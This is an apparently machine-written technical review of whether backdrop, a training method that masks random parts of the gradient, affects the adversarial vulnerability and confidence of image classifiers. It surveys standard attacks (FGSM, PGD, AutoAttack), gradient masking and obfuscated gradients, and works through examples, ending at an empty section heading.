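# Gradient masking and data-dependent noise in training: effects on adversarial vulnerability and classification confidence

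## Adversarial examples, confidence and the two meanings of gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. For example, shifting every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount no viewer would notice, each in a well-chosen direction, can make a network output "dog" instead of "cat". Researchers design most training methods to lower test loss, without this weakness in mind, and methods that lower test loss often make the model more confident too. In *Backdrop*, Golkar and Cranmer (2018) asked whether their training method, which drops random parts of the gradient, makes a model easier or harder to fool, but they left the question to future work.

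### One classification in numbers

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class, whether or not the model predicts it. This loss is near 0 when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ goes to 0. Test loss is the average cross-entropy on data that the model did not train on.

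Suppose a three-class model gets a picture of a cat and computes logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for frog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The model predicts cat with a confidence of 0.71, and the cross-entropy on this picture is 0.35. The logit margin (the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class) is 1.0.

An attacker tries to push that margin below zero while staying within a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the test permits. The size of a change is measured with a norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel value; under $\ell_2$, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples formally. If the model correctly assigns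 $x$ to class $c$, then $z$ is an adversarial example when $z$ is a valid image, its distance from $x$ is at most ε, and the class with the highest score at $z$ is not $c$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why a tiny budget can be enough. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, even though no single value changes by more than $\epsilon$. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. If the gap between the cat and dog scores above were a linear function of the pixels with an average weight magnitude of 0.013, then an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (a common choice, about 8/255 of the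 pixel range) would move the gap by 0.031 × 0.013 × 3,072 ≈ 1.24, which is more than the margin of 1.0.

| Input | Temperature | Cat logit | Dog logit | Prediction | Confidence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cat | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | cat | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Attacked copy | 1 | 1.38 | 1.62 | dog | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Picture of a cat | 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | cat | 0.88 | 0.13 |
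| Attacked copy | 0.5 | 2.76 | 3.24 | dog | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The lower half of the table uses a temperature, a number that divides all the logits. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit. Loss on the original picture falls by more than half and confidence rises to 0.88, but exactly the same perturbations fool the model, because rescaling never changes which class has the largest logit. Test loss can therefore fall and confidence rise with no change in robustness. Real training does more than rescale the logits, so its effect on robustness has to be tested experimentally.

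The table also shows that lowering the temperature raises the loss on the attacked copy, because the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of its predictions at a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Extra confidence can lower test loss by improving the calibration of an underconfident model, or raise it by making an overconfident model's calibration worse.

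The last quantity is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The result depends heavily on the attack used. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the model, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound. If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but, sampling error aside, never too low.

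### What each attack needs from the model

Most attacks use the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels rather than the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one input gradient. Using it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shallow softmax classifier was less confident (79.3%) and wrong even more often (99.9%), though the two models differ in far more than their confidence. High confidence on an input is therefore not a sign that the input is unaltered.

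FGSM is exact when the loss is linear in the input. When the loss curves, one long step in the initial direction can fail to fool the model. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the input gradient at each one, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. It often starts from a random point near the original image. PGD also supplies the training data in adversarial training, the defence that Madry and colleagues made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Each training iteration attacks the current model with PGD, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

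PGD can still fail if its settings are poorly chosen. Croce and Hein mainly blame its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as the loss to maximise. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, halves the step size when progress stalls. They also propose a loss based on a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models with $\ell_\infty$ defences, Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the ratio loss.

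AutoAttack, the set of attacks that came out of this work, has four parts. Three of them, Auto-PGD with each of the two losses and FAB, use input gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and queries it up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for defences, adopted AutoAttack as its standard score and had rated over 120 models with it by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

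A white-box attack uses the model's weights, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. Some black-box attacks, such as Square Attack, search for adversarial examples by querying the model repeatedly. Others compute them on a substitute model, since adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described a substitute-model attack that needs only the target's predicted labels. They started with 100 images, queried the target for labels on those and on synthetic variations, trained a substitute on the labeled images, and ran FGSM against the substitute. After 800 queries, examples computed on a logistic regression substitute fooled a digit classifier on Amazon's machine learning service 96.19% of the time and one on Google's 88.94% of the time. With a neural network as the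 substitute, the rates were 87.44% and 84.50%.

### Two things called gradient masking

Backdrop masks gradients in the literal sense. During training, its masking layers leave the forward pass unchanged and set random parts of the gradient to zero in the backward pass. The masked gradients update the weights, and the masks are not used after training. "Backward masking" is a convenient name for this.

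The literature on attacks uses "gradient masking" differently, to describe a trained model whose input gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples that exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, from the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, and uses "the network's gradients" only for the latter. Backward masking during training is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a model's input gradients useless to an attacker.

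The second sense of the term goes back to the 2017 work on substitute models just described. The researchers noticed that many proposed defences remove the gradient an attacker would follow but leave the errors in place. Their main case was defensive distillation, in which a network trains on another network's softened output probabilities. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled model, but it succeeded at all three distillation temperatures they tried when they ran it on an undistilled substitute and carried the images over.

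Papernot and colleagues tested adversarial training with FGSM. A network trained on perturbations of 0.15 misclassified only 10.12% of adversarial examples from a direct attack at ε = 0.3, but 38.54% of those from a transferred attack. A network trained at 0.3 resisted both, with error rates of 0.91% for the direct attack and 1.31% for the transferred one. They concluded that resistance to very small perturbations is gradient masking, whereas resistance to larger, finite ones can be real. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey, traces the term to defences that shrink input gradients during learning. It concludes that attackers can use transfer to get around a defence that makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't correct the wrong predictions.

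*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that a model can learn gradient masking during training, so masking is not only a property of particular defences. Adversarial training with a one-step attack trains a model to have low loss on the images that attack produces. The model can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface close to the data so that the attack produces harmless images. After such training, an Inception v3 network (an image classifier for ImageNet, a large set of photographs) had an error rate of 26.6% under a white-box one-step attack, but 36.3% when the same attack was transferred from a different, undefended network. On the ordinary Inception v3, the white-box attack was stronger, with an error rate of 69.6% against at most 43.8% for a transferred attack. The defended network's input gradients were larger on average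 than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so the white-box attack was weakened by gradients that pointed in the wrong direction, not by small ones.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masking. They built an adaptive attack for each of these, designed for that particular defence, and broke six completely and one partially. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training and did not rely on masking. Athalye et al. use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes masking inevitable, and distinguish three types.

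Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because the model contains a step without a usable derivative or because of numerical trouble. Goodfellow's 2018 paper gives the example of a staircase function, $h(x) = \mathrm{ceil}(cx)/c$ with $c = 255$, placed in front of a fragile network. The function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels, so the predictions hardly change, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which leaves the attacker with no gradient to follow. The attacker can get around this by running the forward pass as it is and replacing the problematic step with a smooth approximation (for the staircase, the identity) in the backward pass only. This method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Like backdrop, it changes only the backward pass, but it is used by an attacker on a finished model.

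Stochastic gradients arise when a model makes random choices as it predicts, so each gradient reflects a single random draw. The attacker handles this by averaging gradients over many draws. In the original account, vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, which makes the computation extremely deep. The attacker uses a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

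Definitions of vanishing gradients differ. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still ties them to repeated evaluation, while *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) counts any gradient too small or too large to be useful as vanishing or exploding. The difference affects how to classify an ordinary network whose probabilities have reached 1 to the limit of the computer's precision, so that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, reports this in two of its network types, which were trained without any defence against attacks. Under the original definitions this is shattering through numerical instability, though most people would probably say that the gradient has vanished. This type of masking is the most relevant to a method that raises confidence.

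Athalye and his co-authors list signs of gradient masking, which are behaviours that should not occur if an attack is working properly.

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterated one. The iterated attack is strictly stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success. With no limit, the attacker could replace every picture with plain grey.
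4. Random sampling within the budget (100,000 points, say) finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

The conference version of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists only the first four signs, and in it Athalye and colleagues report that every masking defence they knew of showed at least one. The later version adds the fifth, drops that claim, and warns that the list may not cover every case. A model can show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients.

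In Gomes's measurements on CIFAR-10, one masked model became more accurate as the FGSM attack got stronger. After adversarial training with FGSM at 16/255, it classified 71.0% of clean images correctly, 77.0% after an FGSM attack at 8/255, and 88.5% after one at 16/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. Gomes adds to the list of checks for masking a large gap between the results of a one-step attack and those of stronger ones, and argues for treating masking as a matter of degree.

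Gomes also tested a model that is relevant to both meanings of gradient masking. It was trained normally except that the gradients with respect to the weights were clipped, meaning reduced when they got too large. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 54% under FGSM, 11.5% under PGD, 41% under a black-box attack called SPSA, and 0% under AutoAttack. Gomes counts it among the masked models, so changing weight gradients during training may leave a model with unhelpful input gradients afterwards. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single model, clipping gradients is not the same as dropping them, and a plain ResNet-18 in the same table also kept 43% under FGSM and 0% under AutoAttack. The two models differ more clearly under PGD, where the plain network's accuracy was 0%.

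### Noise during training and noise at prediction

Training noise is any randomness in the weight updates. Its most common source is sampling. Write $g_i$ for the weight gradient of the loss on training sample $i$, and $\bar g$ for the average over all $N$ samples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with mini-batches replaces $\bar g$ with the average over $B$ randomly drawn samples. If the draws are independent, that average is right in expectation, and its covariance is

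$$\frac{1}{B} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i - \bar g)(g_i - \bar g)^\top .$$

The size and direction of the noise thus depend on how the samples' gradients differ. In a model with one weight and two training samples, if the gradients are 3 and 3, a batch of one always gives 3 and there is no noise. If they are 1 and 5, the average is still 3, but every batch of one is off by 2. This data-dependent noise fades if the model fits every sample so well that all the individual gradients shrink to zero.

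Backward masking belongs to the same family. Golkar and Cranmer observe that backdrop is identical to mini-batch SGD when the loss is a sum over samples and the mask drops whole samples. The masks can also act within a sample, for instance on patches of an image, and the noise then reflects how the gradients from different patches differ.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate produces the same scatter whether the two gradients above are 3 and 3 or 1 and 5, and the scatter stays the same throughout training unless σ changes. Such noise is mainly used for privacy. Differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, clips each sample's gradient to a maximum length and then adds Gaussian noise, so that nobody can infer much about any one training record from the finished model. DP-SGD usually draws random batches as well, so it combines both kinds of noise with clipping, which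 is not random. An experiment that compares DP-SGD with ordinary training therefore changes both the noise and the clipping.

All of these stop when training stops. The finished model is a fixed function, so an attacker who computes the input gradient twice at the same image gets the same result. This rules out stochastic gradients in the sense of Athalye et al., but not the other two types. If a defence stays random at prediction, for example by randomly resizing each image before classifying it, the noise directly affects the attacker's gradients. High robust accuracy may then mean only that the attack averaged over too few random draws.

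Backdrop could accidentally produce both kinds of gradient masking. A single backward pass can compute gradients for both the weights and the input, and a masking layer zeroes part of any gradient that passes through it. If an evaluator left the masking layers on during an attack, the input gradients would be random and partly zeroed, even though the model's predictions are not random. The evaluator would then measure robustness that disappears once the masks are removed.

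## The backdrop experiments and the question they left open

Mini-batch SGD gets its noise from drawing samples at random, which works well if the training set has many samples and the loss is a sum over them. Golkar and Cranmer designed backdrop for problems where either condition fails. A training set of cosmological simulations or high-resolution medical scans may contain only a few samples, each with a great deal of information. Other losses depend on many samples at once, such as a measure of how well a model ranks all the dogs above all the cats, and a small batch approximates them badly. Backdrop evaluates the loss on the whole input and then drops a random part of the gradient.

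### How the masking layer works

A masking layer sits between two ordinary layers. It receives a vector of $N$ elements, $h_1, \dots, h_N$, each the network's intermediate result for one sample or one patch of an image.

1. In the forward pass, the layer hands the vector on unchanged, and the network computes the loss $f(h)$ as usual.
2. For each element the layer draws a random number $b_n$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 with probability $1-p$.
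3. In the backward pass, the layer multiplies the gradient for element $n$ by $b_n$. It then multiplies the surviving gradients by $N/K$, where $K = \sum_n b_n$ is the number of survivors.
4. The optimiser updates the weights with the result, and the next iteration draws a new mask.

The masked gradient is therefore

$$\hat g = \frac{N}{K} \sum_{n=1}^{N} b_n \, \nabla_\theta h_n \cdot \nabla_{h_n} f(h).$$

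This is the second equation in the backdrop paper. It is inconsistent with the first, which defines the layer and has an extra factor of $1-p$. At $p = 0.97$, the extra factor would shrink the average gradient to 3% of its full size. But Golkar and Cranmer describe the scaling as preserving the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of its absolute values), so the second equation is probably the intended one.

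With this scaling, the masked gradient is right on average. Write $g_n$ for the $n$-th term of the sum without its $b_n$, so that the full gradient is $G = \sum_n g_n$. If the mask keeps exactly $k \geq 1$ elements, every set of $k$ elements is equally likely, so each element survives with probability $k/N$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid K = k] = \frac{N}{k} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{k}{N} \, g_n = G.$$

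For any given weights, backdrop changes only the noise in the gradient. That noise still affects where training ends up. With an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, such as Adam, extra noise can also change the average step.

For example, suppose four patches contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6 to the gradient of one weight, for a total of 12. Keeping two patches and doubling their sum gives 6, 8, 10, 14, 16 or 18 with equal probability, and the average of these is 12. If all four patches contributed 3, every draw would give 12. In general, when $k$ of the $N$ elements are kept, the variance for a single weight is $\frac{N^2}{k}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) S^2$, where $S^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_n (g_n - G/N)^2$ measures how much the contributions differ. This noise is data-dependent in the same sense as the noise of mini-batch SGD.

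The formula fails if the mask keeps nothing, because $K$ is then zero. With independent draws, this happens with probability $p^N$, which is negligible for 2,048 samples at $p = 0.97$ but about 37% for 16 patches at $p = 0.94$, a setting used in one of the experiments below. If the code skips the update in such cases, the average gradient gets smaller but keeps its direction.

When the elements are the samples in a batch, masking reduces what Golkar and Cranmer call the effective batch size, $(N/B)(1-p)$. $N$ is the size of the training set and $B$ is the number of batches, so $N/B$ is the ordinary batch size. A batch of 2,048 with $p = 0.97$ has an effective batch size of about 61, meaning the gradient comes from about 61 samples, although the loss still depends on all 2,048.

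Dropout, the older method that inspired backdrop's name, sets random activations to zero in the forward pass, so it changes the prediction and the loss as well as the gradient. Suppose a model adds the contributions of two units, each equal to 1, to match a target of 2. The error and gradient are then zero, so backdrop leaves the weights unchanged whatever mask it draws. Dropout with a keep rate of 0.5 doubles each unit it keeps, so the output is 0, 2, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and half the squared error averages 1. Gradient descent can lower this average by shrinking the two contributions, even though the original weights fit the target perfectly. Unlike backdrop, dropout therefore adds a penalty to the loss. Golkar and Cranmer add that backdrop avoids dropout's known conflict with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics from the batch.

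### Results where mini-batches fall short

The backdrop paper describes five experiments. In each, Golkar and Cranmer tried a range of learning rates and weight decays (weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step) and reported the average over several models for the best configuration. They say they were not aiming for state-of-the-art performance.

The first experiment used 5,000 cat images and 1,000 dog images from CIFAR-10 for training. The goal was a high ROC AUC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. This quantity has no useful derivative, so the training loss replaced its step function with a sigmoid. Backdrop improved the ROC AUC at every batch size. Adding it at a batch size of 2,048 helped more than cutting the batch size to 32 without it. Batches smaller than 32 made results worse because they approximated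 the ranking loss poorly, but this limit does not apply to the effective batch size.

For the second experiment, they cut CIFAR-10 down to 5,500 training images, with 100 in the first class, 200 in the second and so on up to 1,000. They added a term to the cross-entropy that pushes the classes to a fixed distance $d$ from each other inside the network:

$$L_{dist} = \sum_{c < c'} \left( |\bar v_c - \bar v_{c'}|^2 - d^2 \right)^2,$$

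where $\bar v_c$ is the average of the next-to-last layer's output over class $c$. Without backdrop, smaller batches made this term look better when measured batch by batch, but its value on the whole test set hardly moved. The batch averages had become poor estimates of the class averages, which happened below a batch size of about 200.

Golkar and Cranmer gave each term its own masking layer and trained ten models per setting. Masking generally lowered both test losses, and each mask affected its own term more than the other. At a batch size of 2,048, the best result came from masking 94% of the gradient for the cross-entropy term and 97% for the distance term, which gave effective batch sizes of about 123 and 61. Both are below 200, but the class averages stayed accurate because they were still computed from the full batch.

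The remaining experiments masked parts of images. One used synthetic textures in which large blobs contain many smaller blobs. Its four classes combined a small scale of 9.5 or 10 pixels with a large scale of 80 or 140 pixels. Training used only one 1,024 × 1,024 image per class. One masking layer acted on a 64 × 64 grid of small patches and another on a 4 × 4 grid of large ones. Golkar and Cranmer compared masking with cutting each training image into smaller images. The table gives some of the average accuracies on 100 test images. Guessing would score 25% overall and 50% on each scale.

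| Training | Share masked, small patches | Share masked, large patches | Overall accuracy (%) | Small scale (%) | Large scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0 | 0 | 45.9 | 64.7 | 74.1 |
| Large patches only | 0 | 0.75 | 54.1 | 67.4 | 82.9 |
| Large patches only | 0 | 0.94 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 88.2 |
| Small patches only | 0.99 | 0 | 57.1 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.75 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 98.2 |
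| Both | 0.99 | 0.94 | 66.2 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| Both | 0.999 | 0.94 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 95.0 |
| 512 × 512 crops | – | – | 45.3 | 50.9 | 87.9 |
| 256 × 256 crops | – | – | 34.3 | 53.9 | 55.3 |

All eight settings with masking beat the unmasked network, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The headline improvement, from 45.9% to 66.2%, comes from the best of the eight, and neighboring settings did much worse. The test used only 100 images, so some of that improvement could be luck.

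The other texture experiment used the Ponce dataset, which has 25 classes of 40 photographs each. Golkar and Cranmer trained on 475 images, tested on the other 525, and masked patches of roughly 70 × 60 pixels. Accuracy rose with the masking probability at every batch size from 8 to 256, and it rose more steeply for large batches. Small batches with heavy masking gave the best result. The heaviest masking kept about 2 of 30 patches.

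### Lower test loss on CIFAR-10

The question about adversarial examples comes from the last experiment, ordinary classification on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The loss is a plain sum over samples and the images have no obvious division into parts, so backdrop has no special advantage over mini-batches. The parts come instead from the network, which turns each image into a 6 × 6 grid with ten class scores at every point, averages the scores over the grid, and applies the softmax. Each point depends on a region of the image large enough to classify by itself. The masking layer sits just before the averaging.

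Because the network averages the scores across the 36 grid points, every point receives the same error signal in the backward pass. This signal is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), divided by 36. A masking probability of 0.9 leaves about four points and makes their gradients about nine times larger. The noise comes from differences in how the scores at the 36 points depend on the weights. Like mini-batch noise, it shrinks on images the network already fits well.

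Golkar and Cranmer trained five models for each combination of batch size, from 16 to 2,048, and masking probability, from 0 to 0.9. Test accuracy improved only slightly, and in some cases not statistically significantly, but test loss fell by up to 40%. The reductions were largest for small batches, although too much masking with a small batch made generalisation worse.

The plot shows the ratio of the test loss with backdrop to the test loss without it, so the losses in this example are hypothetical. An average cross-entropy of $L$ means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true classes is $e^{-L}$. A 40% drop in loss from 0.50 to 0.30 would raise this mean from 0.61 to 0.74, which is a substantial change for a model whose accuracy hardly changes.

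Golkar and Cranmer describe the models as making more confident classifications, but they plot only the loss, which can also fall because a model becomes less confident in its mistakes. The 40% reduction is the largest across a grid of settings, not a typical one. Part of the drop could also come from weight decay, which affects the size of the logits, if tuning selected different values with and without backdrop.

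Golkar and Cranmer didn't attack any of these models, and they don't predict whether backdrop would raise or lower vulnerability. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't show which it would do either, because loss can drop by 40% without any change in robustness, as it can with a lower temperature.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an answer. Searches by the paper's title, authors and method found no later test of backdrop against adversarial examples, though they could have missed one inside a paper on another subject. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, since Golkar and Cranmer released their code and researchers routinely run standard attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

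### Related ways of masking gradients

Later work has mostly studied other kinds of masks, and for other reasons. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) split dropout into noise in the forward pass, random masking of the update, and the penalty that arises because dropout uses the same mask in the forward and backward passes. They call the masking part RaM. It computes the full gradient, then zeroes the updates of randomly chosen hidden units and scales up the rest. Like backdrop, RaM leaves the forward pass unchanged and gives the correct gradient on average.

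The backdrop experiments used a network with 4,000 hidden units, trained to separate two classes of MNIST digits with different combinations of dropout's parts switched on. RaM alone performed nearly as well as full dropout. Adding forward noise with independent masks did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

Chizat and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why masking might help. Let $\eta$ be the random step size of a unit. For a very wide network, and ignoring higher-order terms, a training step lowers the loss if

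$$B \, \mathbb{E}[\eta]^2 + C \, \mathbb{E}[\eta^2] \leq A \, \mathbb{E}[\eta],$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the current weights. Masking can raise $\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$ while leaving $\mathbb{E}[\eta]$ unchanged. In practice $B$ is usually much larger than the absolute value of $C$, so a higher $\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$ costs little, and individual units can take steps that would be unstable if every unit took them at once. This concerns how fast and how stably the loss falls, and doesn't bear directly on how the finished model responds to perturbed inputs.

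Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, extended the comparison to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. With a fixed number of training steps and independent masks, the difference between training with dropout and with RaM shrinks at a rate of about $1/L + 1/\sqrt{LM}$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $M$ is the number of hidden units in each. In their experiments on telling the digits 4 and 7 apart, they compared losses but not robust accuracy. Dropout and RaM had nearly the same test loss, and both differed from plain SGD.

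If this equivalence holds in practice, findings about dropout's robustness might carry over to RaM in large residual networks, at least when dropout is not applied to the first and last layers, where the equivalence fails. There is less reason to expect them to carry over to backdrop. Suppose two patches contribute +1 and −1 to the gradient of a weight. The full gradient is zero, so RaM does not move the weight. Backdrop, if it keeps one patch, computes a gradient of +2 or −2. RaM's noise depends on the size of the overall gradient, while backdrop's depends on how the patches' gradients differ, so only backdrop's is data-dependent in the sense used here.

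*Masked Training of Neural Networks with Partial Gradients* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2022) describes a more general template, partial SGD, which perturbs the weights, computes a stochastic gradient at the perturbed point, and applies a masked version of that gradient to the original weights. Dropout fits this template when the perturbation zeroes the same weights that the mask excludes. meProp also fits, since it keeps only the largest entries of the gradient and perturbs nothing. Unlike backdrop's masked gradient, meProp's is biased, because it always drops the small entries.

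Mohtashami and colleagues prove that training reaches a point with a small average squared gradient, below $\varepsilon$, after a number of iterations proportional to at most

$$\frac{q^4 \sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{q^2 (M+1)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ and $M$ describe the noise (this $M$ is unrelated to the number of hidden units above). Without a perturbation, $q$ is the largest ratio, over all steps, of the full gradient's length to the masked gradient's length. If the mask always kept a tenth of the gradient's squared length, $q^4$ would be 100 and the first term would be 100 times larger than without a mask. Backdrop fits the template more simply, as SGD with no mask on the weights and some extra noise in the gradient, as long as that noise satisfies their bound. In either case, the theorem guarantees that training gets close to some stationary point. Many such points can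 exist, with different robustness, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

Several other methods drop parts of the gradient. *An In-depth Study of Stochastic Backpropagation* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) computes gradients from only a subset of the feature maps, which saves memory and time with little loss of accuracy. Golkar and Cranmer had suggested a similar improvement to their own code, which computed the blocked gradients and then multiplied them by zero. "Gradient dropout", from *Rolling the dice for better deep learning performance* (2024), zeroes each parameter's gradient independently for every mini-batch. *ChannelDropBack* (2024) picks one layer at random in each iteration and updates only a random subset of its channels. Gradient Mask, modelled on lateral inhibition between neurons, is closer to the question that backdrop left open because its developers tested it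 against adversarial attacks. Its results belong with the other experiments on masked gradients.

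## What test loss and confidence imply about the distance to an error

Backdrop lowered test loss by up to 40% on CIFAR-10, which Golkar and Cranmer interpreted as a sign that the models had become more confident. Robustness depends on how far an input has to move, in a chosen norm, before the predicted class changes. Robust accuracy under a perfect attack with budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that lie further than ε from a change of class. Neither test loss nor confidence determines that distance, as a few small examples show.

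### Lower loss without higher confidence

If a model classifies a fraction $a$ of the test inputs correctly, its test loss is

$$L = a\,L_{right} + (1-a)\,L_{wrong},$$

where the two terms on the right are the average losses on correct and incorrect answers. Every mistake costs at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because some other class has at least as much probability as the true one. There is no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the average.

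Suppose a two-class model gets 90 of 100 inputs right, giving the true class a probability of 0.99 on each of them and 0.001 on each of the other 10. Its test loss is 0.70, and the correct answers add less than 0.01 to that total. The table compares three ways to change this model without changing any of its predicted classes.

| Change | True-class probability, 90 correct inputs | True-class probability, 10 errors | Test loss | Average confidence |
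|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.991 |
| Less extreme errors | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.989 |
| Full confidence when correct | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Making the errors less extreme cuts the loss by 43% without making the model more confident on any correct answer. Full confidence on all the correct answers would cut it by only about 1%. A temperature of 2.5 cuts the loss by 41% while making the model less confident on every input and leaving the boundary between the classes unchanged. So the loss could drop as much as it does with backdrop while confidence falls.

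This model is overconfident. If an underconfident model, by contrast, gave the true class a probability of 0.6 on the 90 inputs it classified correctly and 0.2 on the 10 it got wrong, raising 0.6 to 0.9 would cut the loss from 0.62 to 0.26. Plotting $L_{right}$ and $L_{wrong}$ separately would show which case is closer to what happened with backdrop. An input that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure at any budget, so only changes on correctly classified inputs can affect robust accuracy, unless the model starts getting some of its errors right.

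### Higher confidence at the same distance

Suppose that confidence on correct answers does rise. Consider a two-class linear model whose logit margin for the true class is $3x_1 + 4x_2$. The model is right when this margin is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), the margin is 5.

The score falls fastest directly against the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so the score falls by 5 per unit of distance, and the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1. Moving by (−0.6, −0.8) leads to (0.4, −0.3), where the score is 0. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, both coordinates can change by the full budget, so the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit and the distance is 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

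Multiplying every score by 4 changes the weights to (12, 16) and the score to 20. Confidence rises from 0.993 to about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. The distances stay at 20/20 = 1 and 20/28 ≈ 0.71.

The gradient of the loss does change. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, derive it for this kind of model. With $p$ as the predicted probability of class 1, $y$ as the label (0 or 1) and $w$ as the weights,

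$$\nabla_x L = (p-y)\,w, \qquad \nabla_x^2 L = p(1-p)\,ww^\top.$$

Rescaling makes the loss flat around the input and much steeper near the boundary. At the input, the length of the gradient falls from about 0.03 to 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the second derivative in the direction of the weights falls from 0.17 to 8 × 10⁻⁷. A second-order approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.12 on the way to the boundary in the original model, and by less than a millionth in the rescaled one. The actual rise is about 0.69 in both, because the loss at the boundary is always $\log 2$.

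Ma and colleagues encountered this problem because their training method penalises the approximate worst-case loss near each image. They reduced the problem by calculating the penalty at a slightly perturbed image instead of the original, but the trained networks were still vulnerable to AutoAttack.

### Margin divided by slope

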